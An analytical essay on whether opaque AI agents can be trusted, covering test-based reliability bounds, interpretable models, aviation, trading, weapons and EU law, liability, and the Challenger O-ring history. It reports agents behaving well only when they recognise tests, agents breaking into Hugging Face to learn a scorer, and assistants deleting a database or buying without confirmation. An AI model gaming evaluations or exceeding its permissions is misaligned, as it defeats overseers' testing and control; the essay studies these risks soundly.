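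People trust each other without knowing how a brain reaches a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. For example, a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to justify it, and a loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. When officials explain a decision, they usually give a few sentences about what they believed and wanted, and nobody expects them to describe the brain activity behind it. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but think machines should have to give roughly the same kind of explanation.

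The comparison between agents and people is fair on transparency. The experiments with planted hints showed that an agent's stated reason may leave out what caused its decision, and a person's may too. But human decision-makers differ from agents in other ways that matter for trust.

An airline can question an employee, compare her answers with her colleagues' accounts, and dismiss her if she lied. Knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. An agent will answer questions too, but the airline cannot punish it, so any penalty has to fall on a company or on the people who used the agent. Durán and Jongsma think this works well enough, since doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. Rudin is less confident, because a prisoner may spend extra years in jail over a typing error in a risk score while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

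Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and alike. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and have different goals, so they may make mistakes, or discriminate, in ways that nobody has seen before. Hill's extreme example is a machine that destroys humanity through a strange interpretation of its instructions. The argument also applies to refunds, where a manager can watch for clerks who are tired, lose their tempers or do favours for friends, but has no comparable list of problems to watch for in an agent.

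Human errors are familiar and, as Hill says, more uniform in kind than an agent's, but people make them on different occasions. One clerk may misread a fare rule that the clerk at the next desk reads correctly. Copies of an agent share the same weights and policy text, so a sentence that misleads one copy may mislead all of them, and thousands of customers could receive the same wrong answer in a night. Both differences are reasons to demand more evidence about an agent than about a new clerk.

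One clear advantage of AI agents over human clerks is that an airline can give an agent the same request a thousand times overnight to see how often it makes a mistake.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose the airline tests its agent on n refund requests and finds no failures. Let p be the agent's true failure rate. If the runs are independent and the requests are typical of those the agent will handle in use, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to find the highest failure rate that remains plausible is to ask what value of p would give such a clean record only one time in twenty:

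(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.3 per cent. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, that rate would produce 300 failures a day. The agent may fail far less often, or never, but the tests alone cannot show it. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the airline would need 300,000 clean runs. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.47 per cent.

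A clean record gives little assurance that an agent will keep running without failure. If an evaluator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after n clean runs they should put the chance that the next m will also be clean at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is roughly even, and the chance that the agent will get through its first day of 100,000 actions without a failure is only about 1 per cent.

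A tester who has good reason to expect a very low failure rate can be more optimistic. But that reason must come from outside the test runs, for example from knowledge of how the agent works or experience with very similar agents. Understanding and testing therefore complement each other, because the more people know about a system, the fewer tests they need to reach the same confidence.

Testing alone cannot show that very dangerous failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such an error to show that a system meets this target. That would take about 340,000 years with one system, or 340 years with a thousand running in parallel.

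Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined the common remedy of having several separately written programs vote on each output. Voting greatly reduces failures if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could confirm such independence at the required level. An airline that runs each refund decision five times and follows the majority makes a similar assumption with less justification, because all five votes come from the same model.

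The problem is milder for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

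Aviation relies on more than test hours. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and engineers model possible failures in advance and classify them by severity. This works because people designed the software and can say what each part is for, but nobody can do that for a language model's weights.

An agent in use accumulates experience much faster than a car. At 100,000 actions a day, a month without a failure would reduce the bound to about one failure in a million actions. But customers would bear the risk while the evidence came in, and the airline might miss some failures, since customers seldom report a refund they should not have received. If the airline notices a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If it notices only one in ten, a month without a known failure is still consistent with about one failure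 a day.

### When clean runs count for less

The rule of three assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but real requests change. If only ten of the 1,000 test requests came from passengers stranded by a storm, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26 per cent for stranded passengers. When a storm closes the airport, almost every request will come from these passengers.

Rabanser and colleagues mention several systems that did well in their makers' internal assessments and then failed in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user.

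The agent may also change. When the developer releases a new model or the airline edits the policy, the clean runs no longer describe the agent in use. The airline can repeat the tests, but 300,000 runs after every edit would be expensive. It could instead argue that the edit was too small to matter, but this requires some understanding of how the agent uses the policy. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) points to a harder version of this problem in financial markets, where agents may keep adapting as conditions change. The usual validation methods work poorly on such agents.

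Test runs can also be less independent than they look. A set of 1,000 requests might consist of 50 situations, each reworded 20 times. If the agent treats every version of a situation the same way, the airline has made only 50 independent observations, and the bound is about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

The same average failure rate is more dangerous when copies of an agent fail together. At 100,000 actions a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent could mean 300 failures every day, which staff could learn to handle, or one day a year on which almost every action goes wrong. Aldridge and colleagues warn that connected agents at different financial institutions could behave alike and destabilise markets, but they do not measure how likely this is. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can go wrong together, but those agents were in contact with one another, so the case is weak evidence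 about copies that work separately.

Good test results can be weaker evidence for a model than for a drug like aspirin, because a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and many now regard it as a serious and growing obstacle to safety testing. Anthropic's audits found signs of it in the company's own models, though its effects on the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 were modest. The effects might be larger in other models, and a model that does well only in tests it recognises would still have an excellent test record.

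If an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of them, only 100 of the airline's 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it will treat real customers. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs is evidence of how it will behave in use. The airline has no reliable way to measure the share of tests that the agent recognises.

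Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mostly to learn how their test's scorer worked, and a refund agent would have no such motive in ordinary use. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. An airline can make its tests more realistic by replaying old requests, and can later check whether the agent refuses similar requests as often in live use as it did in testing. A large difference would be a warning, although a change in customers could also cause it.

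### Does a readable system have to be less accurate?

Much of the tolerance for opaque systems comes from a belief that readable ones perform worse. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, particularly when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or number of arrests. The main example is a model with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

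An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The value of λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one, and it finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

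Rudin also helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On the same data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Because the models' results were readable, the team could find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

These examples support a narrower claim than the word "myth" suggests. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, so the fact that three rules match its accuracy does not show that they can match a modern neural network. Zerilli and colleagues believe that deep networks tend to outperform more readable methods. Grari and colleagues got mixed results when they tested their readable tree on text.

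Accuracy in a test also doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit, because doctors have to interpret a program's output and patients have to act on it. A slightly less accurate program could lead to better health if doctors can see when it has missed something. Only a trial that measures patients' health could show whether the loss of accuracy is worth it.

The trade-off is currently real for agents that carry out long tasks, because no readable system can handle a complicated rebooking as well as a language model can. Rudin, writing before such agents existed, reported never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. That experience was mostly with prediction in areas such as medicine, criminal justice and finance, so it is a poor guide to open-ended work.

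Rudin suggests forbidding companies to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. At the airline, the ban would not affect rebooking but would probably cover refund decisions, because ordinary code can check a ticket's fare class, the time since booking and the customer's insurance. The greatest value of either rule is probably that companies would have to look for an interpretable alternative before claiming that none exists.

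### Where a track record is enough

Testing is enough for many ordinary uses of agents. It works well when the requests are common and similar to those in the tests, when somebody will notice a failure, and when the company can fix it cheaply. An agent that suggests airline seats meets these conditions. Even 300 bad suggestions a day would do little harm, because most customers would choose another seat, and the airline does not need to know why the agent recommended 14C.

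Refund payments are a harder case, but a track record can be enough for small sums if the code limits the size of each payment. If the payment tool blocks anything above €100, 300 wrong payments a day would cost at most €30,000, whatever caused them. The airline doesn't need to understand the model to decide whether it can afford that loss. A wrongful refusal is different because the customer needs a reason she can dispute, and a track record doesn't give her one, however long it is. The airline should base refusals on a readable rule or have an employee review them.

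A track record is not enough when a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, or could affect thousands of people before anyone intervenes. For example, 300,000 clean runs do not justify giving an airline's agent permission to cancel every booking on a flight, particularly if the agent might have recognised the runs as tests. But requiring a full understanding of the model would amount to a ban, since nobody fully understands any large language model. The airline can instead limit the damage, for example with code that lets the agent cancel only one customer's booking at a time and requires an employee's approval for anything larger. If it cannot limit the damage, it should not give the agent that permission.

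## What do existing laws and safety standards demand of systems that cannot be explained?

Regulators in several industries already set how much evidence an automated system needs before anyone may use it. Most of their rules require limits on what the system can do, records of what it did and a way to stop it, but few make approval depend on explaining how the system reaches its decisions. Civil aviation comes closest to requiring this, because engineers must account for the code in critical flight software. European law also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only after the decision is made.

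### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities demand more evidence the worse a failure would be. A manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of a new aircraft failed, and the worst effect determines how carefully it must develop the software for that function. Manufacturers may propose their own way of showing that their software is safe, but most follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European authorities accept.

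| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The objectives concern how engineers write and check the program. They do not include a measured failure rate, because nobody could run enough tests to confirm one. At the higher levels, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and account for any code that no requirement calls for. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies a brake if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. The testers need one pair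 of tests in which changing only the wheel condition changes the result, and another in which changing only the arming condition does.

DO-178C in effect requires an explanation of the program before anyone flies with it, and a language model can't provide one because none of its weights corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised is also pointless, because a model of the simplest design performs almost the same calculations on any text. A test using one sentence from a passenger would exercise nearly the whole program, but the tester would learn little about how the model would handle the next sentence. An airline can still use an agent for refunds, because DO-178C covers only airborne systems.

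The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed separate specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal does not bind manufacturers. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The agency allowed three months for comments and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general rules to each field of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

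In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency describes classifying AI systems by how much authority they have, then adjusting the required assurance to their effect on safety. Explainability is one element of the framework, along with technical robustness and human oversight. To be explainable under the agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, a system should give people information about how it produced its result that they can understand and rely on, in the right detail and at the right time. The right detail depends on who needs the information, because a pilot may have two seconds to read a warning while an accident investigator may have months.

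An agent's chain of thought would be too long for the pilot, and the investigator could not assume it was faithful. The 2024 guidance also covers models that stopped learning before approval. A manufacturer could freeze an agent's weights, but it would also have to control changes to the agent's instructions, tools and memory.

### Trading algorithms

EU rules for algorithmic trading, binding since January 2018, come from MiFID II, a law on financial markets, and a more detailed regulation called RTS 6. They apply when a computer decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement, so they would cover an agent that places orders.

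Before launch, an investment firm must test its algorithm away from the live market. The tests must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and still works when markets are under stress. The firm then sets limits on the number and value of its orders and on the markets it can use. Each year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

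Once the algorithm is running, staff monitor it in real time and must receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. Other controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and regulators can ask for a description of the strategy. But the firm may launch an algorithm without being able to explain each order it will place.

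The 2012 collapse of Knight Capital's trading system is a good argument for this approach. A faulty update at the American broker reactivated old code, which sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Engineers could read every line of the program, but the firm lacked adequate controls to block the orders and good procedures for responding to the failure.

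An agent built on a language model could probably meet most of the EU rules, because ordinary code between the agent and the market can enforce the limits and carry out the kill function. The firm would find it harder to show that the agent does not behave in an unintended manner. If a firm programs an algorithm to sell a share when its price falls by 2 per cent, anyone can tell whether a sale was intended. If the firm instead tells an agent to reduce its exposure to airlines, the agent might bet against a company that supplies jet fuel, and the firm's managers might disagree about whether they had intended that.

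Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the trading system, so a firm that rents its model needs to know when the developer changes it. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so the firm also needs limits that work before an order reaches the market.

### Weapons

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability in military AI. Understandability is how well a particular person can understand a system. A weapon can have either property without the other, as with lithium and Rule 30. For example, an engineer who understands every part of a drone may still not be able to predict what it will do in smoke, or against an enemy who has learned to deceive its sensors.

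The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more operator input. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

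The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Designers need only include these to an "appropriate" degree, which depends partly on how bad an unintended engagement would be. The directive's main principle is that people should exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that it doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

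Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive either review if there is an urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023).

An agent built on a language model could meet the limits on time and area if separate code disabled the weapon outside them. The requirement to function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy is much harder to meet, because the enemy could attempt prompt injection. Whether the agent would count as explainable depends on how the department interprets that word. Engineers can explain an agent's design, data and general operation, but they can't reliably explain why it chose one vehicle over another. A modified weapon also needs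 new approvals if its algorithms have changed so much that the original review no longer covers it. Developers who replace their models every few months would find this slow.

Many military uses of agents may fall outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover an agent that broke into an enemy's network, and arguably would not cover one that only recommended targets to an officer.

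The American armed forces are preparing to give AI a larger part in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The revision envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The department has also announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information more quickly.

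The latest version of the directive listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It dates the order to 5 June 2026, which made the update due by 3 September, but news coverage up to early December gave no sign of a new version.

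The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The published text does not mention explainability. The memorandum does not forbid keeping the 2023 clause on explainable technology in the updated directive, but it gives officials no particular reason to strengthen that clause.

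The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, but a developer that found a similar fault in a military agent would have to persuade the government to act.

The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and officials don't always follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned one official on each of ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously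 monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. But the division that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that companies use to assess people's credit or hire staff, such as an agent that ranks applicants for cabin-crew jobs. An airline's refund agent is not normally high-risk, so the Act requires little more than telling customers they are dealing with an AI system.

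Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret their output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".

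Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 86 lets an applicant ask the airline for an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The airline must then tell her clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

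None of these articles requires anyone to explain how a model's weights produced an output, so an agent built on a language model could meet much of what they require. Its scaffold can record every tool call, provided the agent cannot alter the log, and its provider can publish measured error rates. A stop button is easy to add but harder to make safe. If the airline stops its recruitment agent after it has sent half the rejection emails, someone has to find out which applicants have received one and whether the remaining decisions are sound.

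Human oversight could also be mostly nominal. If the agent ranks 500 applications a day, a recruiter who spends one minute on each would need more than eight hours to review them all. If the airline relied on the agent's stated reasons, it could give an applicant an explanation that appears to satisfy Article 86 without knowing why the agent ranked them as it did.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Those for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either, because it covers only high-risk systems.

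### Data protection

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, when the law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

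The EU Court of Justice explained what this information must contain in a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

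If the company claims that the method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This standard is fairly practical for agents, because a company can test the effect of different data without understanding the model. Suppose the airline reruns a customer's refused refund request 100 times unchanged, and the agent refuses 95 times. The airline then changes only her insurance status to insured and runs the request another 100 times, and the agent refuses four times. The airline can tell her that, with insurance, she would almost certainly have received the refund.

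The airline would need to preserve the conditions of the original decision, including the model version, the policy and the database records. It could also miss influences it didn't think to vary. If the agent uses 20 pieces of personal data, changing each one separately takes 2,000 runs, and changing every pair takes another 19,000. Asking the agent to explain its decision would take less computation, but the explanation might not describe the procedure it actually used.

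It is debatable whether a refused refund affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The airline may also argue that an employee made the final decision. The court considered a related argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and held that the agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. An agent may therefore still be covered by the rules if an employee approves every refusal without examining it.

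### Guidance on agents and audits of developers

Most government documents written specifically for agents are guidance. In January 2026, Singapore's government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary and advises companies to assess and limit risks before deployment. For example, they can restrict the tools an agent can use and require a person to approve important or irreversible actions. The framework also covers testing, gradual deployment, monitoring, and information for users. Companies can follow most of this advice with current language models because it concerns the safeguards and procedures around the model, not its internal workings.

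In February 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which focuses on secure agents that can work with one another. Related federal work covers how an agent proves its identity and its authority to act. An identity standard would help an airline establish which company's agent had cancelled a booking and for whom, but not why the agent did so. The standards would be voluntary unless a law or contract required them.

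Legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the auditing of frontier developers, the companies that develop the most capable models. Outside auditors can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which customers can't check. But if auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan, they can't tell whether the plan was good enough. Auditors of the developer would also learn little about an airline's agent, because the airline supplies the agent's policy, tools and permissions.

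### Liability when nobody can say why

A person who suffers a loss can sometimes win compensation without knowing why an automated system failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages because its website's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and it did not need to establish what had happened inside the program to reach that finding.

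Claims are harder when the victim must show which fault caused the harm, so many scholars believe that opaque and unpredictable AI will defeat ordinary liability law. But Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the law needs specific changes, not a new system. Courts already face similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment.

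Agents are easier to test than patients because investigators can run the same case again. In the earlier example, a note about complaints accounted for about 50 of an agent's 70 refusals, or 71 per cent. In many civil cases, claimants must show that their claim is more likely to be true than not. The 71 per cent would meet that standard if the court accepted the statistics as proof about one customer, which courts are often reluctant to do. If the agent had refused 40 of 100 requests without the note and 70 with it, the note would have accounted for only 30 of the 70 refusals, or 43 per cent. Each customer's claim might then fail, even though about 30 of them had lost their refunds because of the note.

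Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer can be liable for such a defect even if it was careful, whereas a claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a safer design was reasonable. A passenger would find it very difficult to propose a safer design for a language model. But manufacturing defects usually affect individual items that differ from the intended design, such as one bottle with cracked glass, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. Herbosch acknowledges that the traditional distinction does not fit AI neatly. Courts would also have to decide how good training data should be.

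The EU has made some claims easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can rebut the presumption, so it has a reason to keep good records. English courts, by contrast, initially presume that a computer was working properly. The EU directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, so a passenger who has lost only the price of a ticket would need to rely on contract or consumer law.

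Responsibility may also be divided among the model's developer, the airline, the platform's operator and the supplier of a faulty tool. Syed and colleagues' list of governance failures of agents includes cases where no liable party can be identified. A passenger can usually avoid this problem by suing the airline that sold her the ticket. The airline can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, since it had a chance to negotiate terms with them.

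People who never chose to deal with an agent are in a weaker position. Herbosch compares a driver who decides to use a self-driving car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in her care. Hugging Face was like the patient when OpenAI's agents attacked it, since it had not agreed to take part in the test. A negligence claim over such an attack would probably depend more on whether the developer had taken reasonable care to contain its agents than on what the agents were trying to achieve. If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the claim could fail and the victim would bear the loss.

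Strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, would make the developer pay in that case. It would also encourage developers to hold back agents whose behaviour they can't predict. But Herbosch points out in an economic analysis that the benefits of an AI system may go largely to people other than those who pay for its harm. A developer that had to pay for every injury might then withhold an agent that would have done more good than harm. This objection is stronger for an agent that helps diagnose rare diseases than for one that handles an airline's refunds, because the airline keeps much of the money the agent saves.

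## How do people and organisations come to accept decisions they cannot explain?

Few laws require a company to explain how an automated system reaches its decisions before using it, so most organisations decide for themselves how much they need to understand. They can lower that standard over several years without deciding to. The best-documented example concerns rubber seals on a rocket. The managers responsible for them had to choose whether to keep using seals that behaved in ways nobody had predicted but had not yet caused serious harm. An airline whose AI agent sometimes does odd things faces the same choice.

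### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with a primary and a backup rubber O-ring sealing each joint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the history of these joints to develop the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from a standard because no disaster has followed.

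According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the booster joints at all. In 1977 a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly when it should have tightened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design, but Thiokol did not believe the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed.

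The first unexpected damage came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, when gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported it at the headquarters review before the next flight. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol supplied a technical justification. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA officially accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle returned safely.

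From then on, reviewers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger deviations.

During an unusually cold launch in January 1985, gas got past a primary ring and, for the first time, heated the backup ring. Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable. Its analysis was 18 pages long at one stage of NASA's review, but the version that reached the top level was a single page that did not mention temperature.

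Three months later, a primary ring in another type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed. The backup ring held but also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded with a "launch constraint", which required managers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. Engineers had started work on a fix, but Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that they "really weren't rushing".

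The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The managers looked only at the flights on which O-rings were damaged and saw no connection with temperature. They should also have looked at the flights without damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the O-ring joint was at about 31°F when the shuttle took off. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections or the joint's recent history.

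### How staff could follow the rules and still go wrong

When Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster, she expected to find that NASA managers under pressure had knowingly broken the rules. Instead, she found from the records that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure, as she explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The warnings before the Challenger accident were hard to recognise. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes some as mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Other warnings were weak because they came in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as record cold. Eventually the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was working as predicted. One more fault did not stand out, because the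 shuttle was an experimental vehicle with faults in many parts on every mission. Staff also believed that by following all the rules, they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

NASA staff did not follow every rule. The commission found, for example, that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to more senior managers, as NASA required. Vaughan argues that staff followed the rules as they had come to understand them. An engineer who approved a flight with 0.05 inches of erosion in 1985 was correctly applying that year's standard. An airline with the same problem could not solve it by hiring more honest or more obedient people.

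The evidence for this account has two weaknesses. First, the Columbia board reached very similar conclusions about a different fault, in which foam repeatedly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, but this isn't independent confirmation. Vaughan worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Second, investigators study organisations that have had disasters, and nobody knows how many others relaxed a standard in the same way without having one. The two shuttle accidents therefore show how people come to accept a danger, but not how often this leads to disaster.

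### What 24 safe flights proved

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100 and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

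The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch could not settle this disagreement. Such a run was almost certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, but there was still a 79 per cent chance of it if the risk was 1 in 100. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent.

The damaged O-rings were much better evidence than the safe flights, and Feynman thought NASA had misread them. Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that the worst recent erosion had reached only a third of a ring's radius, while in tests a ring did not fail until it was cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the erosion to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the engineers designed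 the beam not to crack.

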